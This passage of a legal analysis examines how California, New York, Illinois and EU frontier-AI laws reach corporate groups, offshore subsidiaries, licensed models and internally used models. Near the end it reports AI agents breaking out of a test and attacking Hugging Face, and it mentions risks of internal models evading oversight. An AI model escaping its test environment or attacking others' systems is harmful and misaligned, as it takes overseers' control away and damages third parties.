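The laws are less clear about a company whose owner gives up control partway through a year. Suppose Alder owned 60% of Birch throughout 2026 and cuts its stake to 30% in June 2027, giving up control. Birch stops being large in June if "affiliates" means its present affiliates, but stays large until the end of December if the word means its affiliates in 2026, when the revenue arose.

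The choice has the opposite effect when Alder buys a laboratory. Counting present affiliates makes the laboratory large on the day of the purchase, while counting past affiliates delays the change until the following January. The present-affiliates reading seems more natural because it reflects the resources a developer can draw on now, but a company planning a sale shouldn't assume a court will agree.

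A company that earns little can stay below the revenue threshold indefinitely, however much money it raises. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at its launch that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, and it later raised billions of dollars from investors. A laboratory with that plan could train a frontier model and have almost no revenue for years. During those years, it would be a large frontier developer only if a company with enough revenue controlled it.

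### What a developer below the line still owes

| Duty | Not large | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework, published and followed | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluation at release | No | Yes |
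| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| New York disclosure statement and share of costs | No | Yes |
| California ban on retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| California anonymous channel for staff reports | No | Yes |

The difference is greatest for a model that the company never releases. Before release, a smaller developer's main duty to the state is to report critical safety incidents. The civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers, which weakens the smaller developer's remaining duties.

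By contrast, Alder Offshore would keep every duty in the right-hand column that applies to its conduct. In structure D, where only the group uses the model, those duties include the framework and the regular summaries of internal risk.

New York's disclosure statement might not reveal Alder's stake in Birch. Only large developers have to file it, so Birch would file only after accepting that Alder controls it or earning more than $500 million alone. Even then, Birch might not have to name Alder. When the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the New York State Senate's text requires the names only of those who beneficially own 50% or more of the developer. If Birch were listed on a stock exchange, Alder could hold 49% without appearing on the form.

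### Why California settled on $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. The committee added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Under that threshold, Birch would have counted as large on its own revenue, whoever controlled it.

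The threshold had risen to $500 million by 2 September, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from 11 September, lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The threshold applied to the heavier duties, and the final amendments also gave developers below it a basic transparency duty.

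At the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, explained the division by saying he didn't want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. A witness for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Neither explained why the figure should be $500 million rather than, say, $300 million.

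Wiener also argued that training at this scale costs so much that few laboratories can do it. Most frontier developers therefore probably have a lot of money, but it can come from investors as well as from customers.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted the governor's expert group, which had warned that company-level thresholds could miss small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and could cover big companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

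Out of Control's *More on SB 53* makes a similar criticism, noting that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Hardly any of them train frontier models, so the number is better evidence that revenue identifies AI developers poorly than that the law burdens many companies. More seriously for structure C, the piece also argues that a revenue threshold can favour large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies, as Alder does when it licenses a model from an independent Birch.

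The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

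The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the California Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the law's definitions, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. An undefined control test does badly on all three. "Affiliate" isn't among the terms to review, though the department could address control when it reviews the definition of "large frontier developer".

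The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. In August, the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still showed no filed report. Anyone applying the $500 million test in 2027 should check whether one has been filed since.

A separate panel of experts gave Governor Newsom much broader recommendations on 18 November 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing of models. Neither that article nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions a change to the revenue threshold. If the legislature applied the standards to every developer, a spun-out company would gain much less from being small.

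### The EU's rules for models of any owner

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is at twelve times the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and its provider must meet the full duties whether its revenue is $6 billion or zero.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis lists the criteria by which the Commission can designate a model below that threshold, including the model's size, training cost, energy use, test results and number of users. Reaching 10,000 registered business users can count towards designation. These criteria concern the model and its market reach, so Birch can't lower its EU duties by showing that Alder has no control over it.

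## What ties an offshore developer to New York, California or Illinois

Alder's revenue makes Alder Offshore a large frontier developer wherever it is incorporated, but it has duties under a state's law only if that law applies to the company or its model. New York's RAISE Act lists the connections to the state that make it apply. California's SB 53 lists none, and the newer Illinois law mentions them in only one section.

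### Development, deployment and operation in New York

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company could therefore sell payroll software from a Manhattan office and be outside the Act if its frontier model had no link to New York. Morrison Foerster addresses its compliance advice to "companies that do business in New York", a shorthand that is broader than the statute. A registered developer has to list its New York offices, but having an office there doesn't mean a developer has to register.

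The Act doesn't define "developed". Its compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a team that does either is presumably developing the model. Suppose three of Alder's engineers in New York City design the reward system for a model that Alder Offshore trains on computers abroad. Part of the development happens in New York, and the words "in part" set no minimum share. A court might disregard trivial work, like a bug that an engineer fixes on a short visit, but a company couldn't safely rely on that. Testing is less clear, because the definition of "deploy" treats "developing or evaluating" a model as two activities. A New York team that only runs safety tests may therefore not be developing the model.

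A training run that uses a data centre in Buffalo also ties an offshore developer to New York, because development then takes place partly in the state, whether the developer owns or rents the computers. The Act exempts New York's accredited colleges when they do academic research, but the exemption does not cover a company that fine-tunes its model with a college's help.

"Deployed" depends on access by third parties. Section 1425 doesn't specify whether deployment happens where the server is or where the customer is. The customer's location makes more sense, since otherwise a developer could run its servers in New Jersey and sell to customers in Manhattan without deploying anything in New York. An interface open to New York customers is therefore enough to count as deployment there, and a single customer would probably satisfy "in part". A developer that wants to avoid this has to turn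 New Yorkers away in practice, by checking addresses and blocking connections. Terms of service that exclude them would help little if they can sign up anyway, and a developer that lets anyone download its weights can hardly exclude them.

A model most clearly operates in New York when a server there runs it, even if every user is elsewhere. The location is less clear when an employee in Manhattan uses a model running on a server in Iceland, because the developer would argue that only the employee is in New York. That argument is weaker for an AI agent that edits files and runs programs on the employee's computer, because part of its work happens in New York.

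Someone other than the developer can create the connection. Suppose Alder Offshore licenses a model's weights to a company in Ohio, which runs them on a server in Albany. The model is then operating in New York, which satisfies section 1425 even though Alder Offshore did nothing there. The registration rule in section 1428 is narrower and applies only when the developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state. New York would require a safety framework and incident reports from Alder Offshore for this model, but the company could argue that it need not register. It could avoid these requirements by forbidding its licensee to run the model in New York, if it could enforce that term.

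The limit applies to each model separately. If Alder Offshore makes one model for New York customers and another that never has any link to the state, the Act covers only the first.

### California's silence

SB 53's definitions set no territorial limit, and neither does the rest of the act. The closest provision in the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is in the whistleblower section. It lets an employee seek an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly happened or where the person "resides or transacts business". This helps an employee choose a court within California but doesn't limit which developers owe duties under the act.

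When a statute doesn't say where it applies, California courts presume that the legislature did not mean it to govern events outside the state. The California Supreme Court applied this presumption in *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), when it refused to extend the state's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska. Courts set the presumption aside if the statute clearly expresses a wider intention, or if they can reasonably infer one from its language, purpose, subject matter or history.

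Later cases show that much depends on which conduct the statute regulates and where that conduct happens:

- In *Diamond Multimedia Systems v. Superior Court* (1999), investors outside California could use its securities law against a company that had allegedly misled the market from within the state. The presumption didn't protect the company because its own conduct was in California.
- In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), California's overtime law covered visiting employees for the days they worked in the state. But the court would not apply the state's unfair competition law to their work elsewhere, even though Oracle had decided in California not to pay them overtime.
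- In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), which concerned pay statements for flight crews who worked mostly in the air or in other states, the court asked what connection to California that particular law required. It was enough that an employee was based in California and did not work mainly in any other state.

Alder would cite *Sullivan* to argue that approving a foreign training run from San Francisco doesn't bring the run under California law, just as Oracle's decision didn't bring work in other states under it. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it and report to a California office; it doesn't regulate the training itself. If Alder initiated the training and so is itself a frontier developer, *Diamond* is the closer case, because Alder's failure to publish or report happens at its San Francisco headquarters.

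Alder Offshore has a better argument against having duties of its own, since its staff and computers are abroad. That argument is much weaker if Alder sells the model to Californians. SB 53's purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, and the risk from a model offered in California doesn't depend on where it was trained. The instruction to construe the law liberally supports the same result. A developer that trains abroad, has no staff in California and offers nothing there is probably outside the law, even though it literally fits the definitions.

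If Alder moves its risk assessors to Alder Offshore and they live and work abroad, they may lose California's protection against retaliation. *Ward* and *Sullivan* both tied employment rights to an employee's base or work in the state, and SB 53's whistleblower section does not clearly cover foreign workplaces.

### Illinois's partial limit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies New York's registration rule. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file if any part of its work on a frontier model, from development to operation, takes place in Illinois. The developer must renew the statement every year, rather than every two years as in New York.

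The Illinois law has no equivalent of section 1425, so its other duties, like California's, have no stated territorial limit. Those Illinois duties include the safety framework and the independent audit, which both start in 2028. An official could argue that the legislature knew how to limit a duty to Illinois, did so for registration and deliberately set no such limit on the rest. A developer would answer that section 18 only states a limit that a court would presume anyway.

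The developer's argument is stronger in Illinois than it would be in California. Illinois courts apply a statute outside the state only if its express provisions show a clear intention to do so, while a California court may infer that intention from the statute's purpose. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud law covered a transaction only if its circumstances occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. If a court applied that test to the duty to publish a framework, Alder Offshore, with a few engineers in Chicago, would have to register but might not have to publish one.

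Illinois also defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as a person who trains a frontier model or initiates its training. The definition does not test how much computing power "the person has used", which leaves less room for the argument in structure B that each company should count only its own operations. Illinois adopted New York's definition of "person", which includes a group acting in concert.

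Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That follows from section 1425 of the New York law. Neither California's law nor most of the Illinois law makes access by local users the test, so for those the conclusion is a reasonable prediction about what courts will decide.

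### Supplying a parent or sister company

All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to a "third party", but none defines that term. Alder and Alder Offshore are separate persons in company law, so Alder could be a third party to its own subsidiary. In ordinary speech, though, few people would call a parent company a third party when its subsidiary builds something for it.

The texts give some support to both readings. The legislatures defined "affiliate" but used the word only in the revenue test, and they did not write "a third party other than an affiliate", which suggests that an affiliate can be a third party. But the laws also have separate rules for "internal use", and large groups commonly employ people through several companies. If each company were a third party to the others, a group that gave its own staff a new coding tool would have deployed it and would have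 to publish a transparency report. Treating the group as a whole therefore seems the better reading, especially in New York and Illinois, where affiliates acting together can count as one person.

In structure D, the group has a duty whether or not Alder counts as a third party. If Alder is a third party, Alder Offshore deploys the model by handing it over and must publish a report. If it is not, its engineers' work with the model looks like internal use, and the summaries sent to the state must cover the risks. The group would escape both duties only if it persuaded an official to treat Alder as part of the group when deciding whether the model was deployed, but as a third party when deciding whether its use was internal. An official should ask the group whether Alder is a third party and get the answer in writing. The question matters less if Alder initiated the training, because the model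 is then one of Alder's own frontier models and its staff's use of it is internal either way.

The group might also rely on the exception for access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating "the frontier model", arguing that Alder's engineers use the model to build its successor. But "the frontier model" means the one supplied, and using it to build a different model doesn't fit those words. Illinois's version adds "researching", again only for the model supplied.

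In Structure C, if Alder doesn't control Birch and the two didn't train the model together, Alder is a third party. Birch therefore deploys the model by licensing it to Alder, even if no one outside Alder ever uses it.

In structure A, Alder's customers are third parties. If some are in New York, the model is deployed there, which satisfies section 1425 no matter which company signs the sales contracts. Alder Offshore therefore can't avoid the safety framework by leaving sales to its parent.

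### Models that only the group uses

An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill, S6953-A, would have covered structure D more directly. It defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model as well as making it available to others, with exceptions for training, developing or evaluating a model and for complying with the law. Under that definition, Alder Offshore would have needed a written safety protocol before the group used the model for ordinary work, and the bill would have barred that use if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

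The final text of the RAISE Act dropped "use" from the definition of "deploy" but kept the wording of section 1425. The Act therefore covers an internal model only if its development or operation has a link to New York.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how four American and European regimes treat models that stay inside a company. They found that California and New York require public transparency reports only for models released to outsiders. But companies often use versions with fewer safeguards internally, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let these models change code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers never see these versions, so officials get few signals that they exist.

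Kwon and Casper also criticize both laws for not defining "extensively". A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", and a company could claim that its internal use never reached that level. The criticism is fair, but the word appears only in that requirement. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use in general, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The duty to send the state regular summaries doesn't use the word either, and incident reports must indicate whether internal use was involved.

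A more serious weakness is that the summaries cover "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that makes few assessments has little to send. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and a state can penalize a large developer for departing from it, but the developer writes the framework and decides how demanding it is. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February. If the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, the model can become much more capable before the company has to report it. New York has slightly more influence over timing because its office must agree to any schedule other than every three months, while a California developer may set a different reasonable schedule by written notice.

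A large developer like Alder Offshore does not need to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps inside the group, but the requirements for the framework, the summaries and the incident reports still apply. Whether it owes these to a particular state still depends on location. Every row of the table assumes that Alder ordered the training from San Francisco.

| Structure D: where the group works on or uses the model | RAISE Act | SB 53 | Illinois registration |
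|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use it in San Francisco; the servers are abroad | Outside | Probably covered | Outside |
| Staff also use it in New York; the servers are abroad | Arguable | Probably covered | Outside |
| Staff use it abroad; engineers in New York helped train it | Covered | Arguable | Outside |
| Staff use it abroad; Alder Offshore runs it on a server in Chicago | Outside | Arguable | Covered |
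| All staff and servers are abroad | Outside | Arguable, through Alder's decisions | Outside |

A group that never releases the model and keeps its developers and servers outside New York can therefore easily avoid that state's law. California's law is harder for this group to avoid because the group has its headquarters there. Officials may also struggle to find out which case applies. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator often has to show that an internal model is covered before it can demand the facts that would show whether it is. New York's registration list names developers but not the models they use internally.

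### State power over conduct elsewhere

Even a clear statute can go beyond a state's power. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states and with foreign countries. Courts infer that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or excessively burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause.

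The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost of changing the pens. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct outside the state. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that rule. Many ordinary state laws affect how outsiders do business, and California was regulating only what people sold within its borders.

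The producers also relied on the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A majority rejected this claim too, for differing reasons, but six justices would have kept the test, so a law that imposes a large burden for a small benefit could still be challenged.

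*Ross* supports the main applications of the frontier laws. If a state may ban the sale of pork because of how a farmer in Iowa raised the pigs, New York can probably require a company that offers a model to New Yorkers to publish how it manages the model's risks, even if all the training took place abroad. Applying the law to development in New York is even easier to justify because the conduct occurs in the state.

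The Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), a federal appeals court relied on that distinction to keep blocking a Minnesota law against large price increases for generic drugs, because the law affected sales between companies outside Minnesota. A court might similarly block California from applying SB 53 to a foreign developer with no Californian staff, users or customers. Courts also prefer to read statutes so as to avoid constitutional doubt, which gives them another reason to find an implied territorial limit in SB 53. Such a limit would help Alder little, because it runs its business from San Francisco.

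Alder Offshore could add that it is a foreign company and that states have less freedom to burden foreign commerce. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the United States needs to speak with one voice in foreign trade. But in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court let California calculate a British banking group's tax from a share of the group's worldwide income. Counting Alder's revenue to decide whether Alder Offshore is large seems no more intrusive than California's tax method.

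xAI has already raised the commerce argument against an AI law, in a suit filed on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company argued that the law applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was developed or used, and that it also failed the *Pike* test. *Ross* makes the first claim harder to win, because an effect on even one resident connects the system to the state. The *Pike* claim depends on evidence about costs, and the Colorado law was more vulnerable to it than the frontier laws are. xAI claimed that it would have to redesign or retrain its Grok model to comply, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require documents.

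A frontier developer could still argue that each new state adds deadlines, filings and audits, and that it can't sensibly train a separate model for every state. Crowell & Moring reports projections of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so more companies may make this argument. The states can reply that their requirements overlap but don't conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can serve all three states if it covers what each requires. The burden would be harder to defend if one state required changes to the model itself, because the developer would probably have to make those changes for everyone.

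The federal government has not yet tested these arguments. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force called for by the president's executive order on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Justice Department joined xAI's case on 24 April, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since that order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). In its own complaint, the department relied on equal protection and objected to what the Colorado law required of developers. That argument has little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have no rules on discrimination.

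Colorado replaced its law before the court decided any of these questions. No suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 appears to have been reported by December 2026. But the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and a developer may prefer not to sue until a state tries to enforce one of the three.

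## When an offshore developer places a model on the EU market

SB 53 leaves the courts to decide whether it applies to a company abroad, but the EU rules are explicit. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Alder Offshore's place of incorporation therefore makes no difference. The location of its computers doesn't matter either, because the provision doesn't mention training.

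The same rule can leave a European company outside the duties for general-purpose models. If a company in Paris trains a model in France and supplies it only in Brazil, it hasn't placed the model on the EU market.

Article 2 has other grounds for applying the Act, but they concern AI systems, the products that people make by adding parts such as a user interface to a model. For example, the Act can cover a foreign company's system if someone uses its output in the Union. The Act has no such rule for a model on its own.

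The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change Article 2(1)(a) or the definition of placing on the market in Article 3. It took effect on 27 July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, added new prohibitions and strengthened enforcement.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

The European Commission's official online copy of *Article 3* defines placing a model on the market as making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for others to use or distribute there "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays.

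The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list ways of doing this for the first time in the Union:

- offering the model through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers
- uploading it to a public repository for download
- offering it through a cloud computing service
- copying it onto a customer's own computers
- building it into a chatbot on a website or into an app that people get from an app store.

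A developer that offers a model through a programming interface or a chatbot doesn't have to bring the model's weights into Europe. Alder Offshore could keep them on a server in Singapore and still place the model on the EU market by selling access to a customer in Madrid.

It is less clear whether a developer has placed a model on the EU market if it did not seek European customers but some found its website. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general notice on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, the test for online sales is whether the seller directs its offer at the Union, judging by facts such as the languages, the means of payment and the places it delivers to. It is not enough that people in Europe can open the website. No court has applied this test to a general-purpose model, but a developer that knowingly bills customers in Madrid would struggle to argue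 that it supplies nothing there.

### Putting another company between the developer and the customer

A group might try to keep the developer out of the Act by having a different company deal with Europeans. The Act addresses this for AI systems through rules for importers, which bring a foreign company's system onto the market, and distributors, which pass a system along. But both definitions cover only systems, not models. Apart from the representative that a foreign provider must appoint, the provider is the only company in the chain with duties for the model itself.

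If one company develops a model and another sells it under its own name, a very literal reading of the definition of "provider" could leave the model with no provider. The Commission's guidelines avoid that result in most cases.

**An EU sales affiliate.** Suppose Alder sets up an Irish subsidiary that signs every contract with European customers, while Alder Offshore trains the model on Alder's orders. Under the guidelines, a company is the provider if it has a model developed and first makes it available to a downstream company on the EU market. Alder does this when it gives the Irish subsidiary the model to sell. Alder could argue that a transfer within a group isn't a commercial supply, which would make the subsidiary's sale to a customer the first supply. Even then, Alder would probably be the provider, because the subsidiary would be selling Alder's model under Alder's brand and on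 Alder's behalf.

**An independent reseller** is not the provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. For example, a German cloud company might list the model in its catalogue under Alder's name and take a commission. In a similar example in the guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to a repository hosted by another company is the provider.

The rules are weaker against a reseller that acts without permission. Suppose an American company buys access to the model under a contract that forbids use in Europe, then sells that access to Europeans. The reseller, not Alder, has supplied the model for use in the Union, but the reseller didn't develop it. The guidelines cover a customer that builds a model into a product, but not one that resells the model by itself. This gap is probably small, because a reseller that adds its own interface has built a product. Alder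 would also weaken its position if it learned of the European sales and kept supplying the reseller.

**A licence to a company with its own brand.** A telecom company in Milan might license Alder's model and sell it as an assistant under its own brand. Alder would remain the provider of the model because it supplied the model in Italy, while the telecom company would be the provider of the assistant, which is an AI system. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but no equivalent rule exists for models.

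The first supply was to the telecom company, and Alder presumably made it under its own name. That would answer any claim by Alder that it never used its name on the Italian market. The answer changes if the telecom company commissioned the model, because commissioning counts as having the model developed, and the company sells it under its own brand.

**An open release.** If Alder publishes the weights for anyone to download, including people in the EU, it places the model on the EU market. A free release counts if it is part of a commercial activity, which the Blue Guide describes as supplying goods in a business-related context. A company with $6 billion in revenue that gives a model away to attract developers would find it hard to deny that the release is commercial.

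The Act exempts some open-source models from the duties to write technical documentation and appoint a representative. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so Alder can't use it. Developers of smaller open models still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

In structure C, suppose Birch trained the model on its own account and licenses it to Alder in San Francisco, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the app goes on sale there, and it treats Birch as the provider, even though Birch handed over the model outside the EU.

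Birch can avoid this if it has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products that customers intend to sell there. If Birch does that and Alder sells the app in Europe anyway, the Commission treats Alder as the provider of the model.

Licences vary in how completely they exclude the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, withheld the rights to the multimodal versions (which process images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU. But it let Europeans use products that contained those models, so an American company could build such a product and sell it in France. The licence therefore falls short of the exclusion the Commission describes. Tencent's licence for some of its Hunyuan models comes closer, since it states that it does not apply in the EU and forbids use outside its permitted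 territory.

Alder had the model developed, so it is the provider of any version it sells in Europe, even if the licence from its subsidiary, Alder Offshore, excludes the EU market. If Birch trained the model and excludes that market in its licence to Alder, the provider's duties move from Birch to Alder. Alder would then have to document training that it did not run and assess the risks of a model whose weights it might not hold. It would probably insist on getting Birch's records, or pay Birch to accept the duties. If Birch helped with the European launch or took a share of the European sales, its exclusion would no longer look unequivocal.

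The Commission's position on excluded territories fits poorly with the definition of a provider, because when Alder merely licenses a finished model, it has neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission justifies its reading as necessary to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the Union complies with the Act. Alder could challenge that reading in court, since the guidelines aren't binding. If Alder won, the model might have no provider, or the court might put the duties back on Birch.

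| Route to European customers | Provider of the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alder sells through an Irish subsidiary | Alder | Article 3(3) and the guidelines on first supply to a downstream company |
| A German cloud company resells it under Alder's name | Alder | The same, and the guidelines' repository example |
| A Milan telecom company sells it under its own brand | Alder, unless the telecom company commissioned the model | Article 3(3); Article 25's rebranding rule covers only high-risk systems |
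| Alder publishes the weights | Alder | Article 3(10), which includes free supply |
| Birch licenses it abroad without excluding the EU, and Alder builds it into an EU product | Birch | The guidelines on integration |
| The same, but Birch clearly excludes the EU | Alder | The guidelines on excluded use; Article 3(3) fits poorly |

The corporate group can fully avoid the EU's AI rules only by withdrawing from the EU, so that nobody supplies the model there or sells a product built on it.

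### Systemic risk in all four structures

Alder's model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train in all four structures, well above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The presumption is based on the model's total, so it does not depend on which company performed the operations.

Structure B keeps each company below the American threshold, but both companies' shares exceed the European one. To keep every share at or below 10^25, the group would have to split the work among at least twelve companies, but the total would still count under the law. The Commission can change the threshold, but even a tenfold increase would leave this model above it.

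A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. If Alder already plans to sell the model in Europe, it may therefore have to notify the Commission while Alder Offshore is still training the model.

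A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. This argument could become realistic for Alder. If the leading models used 10^27 operations by the time it launched, a model with 1.2 × 10^26 might be well behind them. But Alder would have to prove its case, and the Commission would consider how far the model exceeded the threshold. Safety measures don't count in the provider's favour here, because they reduce a risk that the model still has. The duties apply unless and until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the argument.

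### Recital 97 and the internal model

In structure D, Alder Offshore trains the model and only the group uses it. The most relevant text is recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* reproduces it in full.

The recital exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the guidelines treat internal use as placing the model on the market when it is essential to such a product or service, or when it affects the rights of people in the Union.

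Much therefore depends on what Alder does with the model:

- If the model checks every payment that Alder's European customers make before the payment goes through, Alder can't provide the service without it. The model has been placed on the market even though no customer has access to it.
- If Alder uses the model to choose among applicants for a job in Paris, it affects their rights, with the same result.
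- If engineers use the model to write software that Alder sells in Europe, the answer is arguable. Alder would say that its engineers could write the same software without the model, only more slowly. That becomes harder to say if the company has cut its engineering staff because the model does their work.
- If engineers in San Francisco use it only to explore ideas that never reach a product, neither condition brings it under the Act.

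The exemption covers only the use of an "own model", so it could also depend on how the group describes its structure. If Alder says that Alder Offshore developed the model independently, Alder is using another company's model, which the exemption doesn't cover. If Alder says it ordered the model, it can claim the exemption but is also more likely to be the provider.

The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On a broad reading, this removes the exemption for a model of this size, so the group would have to meet the full obligations even if only engineers in San Francisco used the model.

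That reading goes too far. Under the same recital, the obligations apply once a model is on the market, and Article 2(1)(a) makes that a condition of coverage. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital isn't binding and can't justify a reading clearly contrary to the law's wording. The Act also regulates use explicitly elsewhere. Its latest prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, has applied since 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it forbids using such a system in the EU as well as selling one. Article 2(1)(a) has no similar wording for models.

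The word "always" could still matter if the group uses the model inside the Union. Suppose Alder Offshore gives an Irish subsidiary access to the model, and the subsidiary's staff use it only for internal work. A separate company in the Union has then received the model for use there. The internal-use exemption might cover an ordinary model used this way, but "always" suggests that it does not cover one with systemic risk. An official would have a reasonable case for applying the Act, although the group could reply that sharing a tool among its own companies isn't a commercial supply.

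The group might also call the model unfinished and invoke Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before release. But if Alder's engineers use the model every day for ordinary work, they are no longer only developing or testing it.

Events in 2026 have made the testing exclusion more contentious. More than 700 AI agents built on two OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official then said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers the Act applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

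This position has little support in the definitions. An escaped model has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission might cite the last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps testing in real-world conditions inside the Act, but that phrase refers to the deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is unlikely to fit that description. According to Punto Informatico, the interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies concerned. If it survived a court challenge, structure D would offer less protection, because an accident could bring an internal model under the Act.

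The Commission was still gathering facts in late 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to model providers to 24 August 2026. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December, there appear to have been no reports of a Commission decision on whether an internal model is covered or which company in a group is the provider.

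### Facebook's change of contracting company

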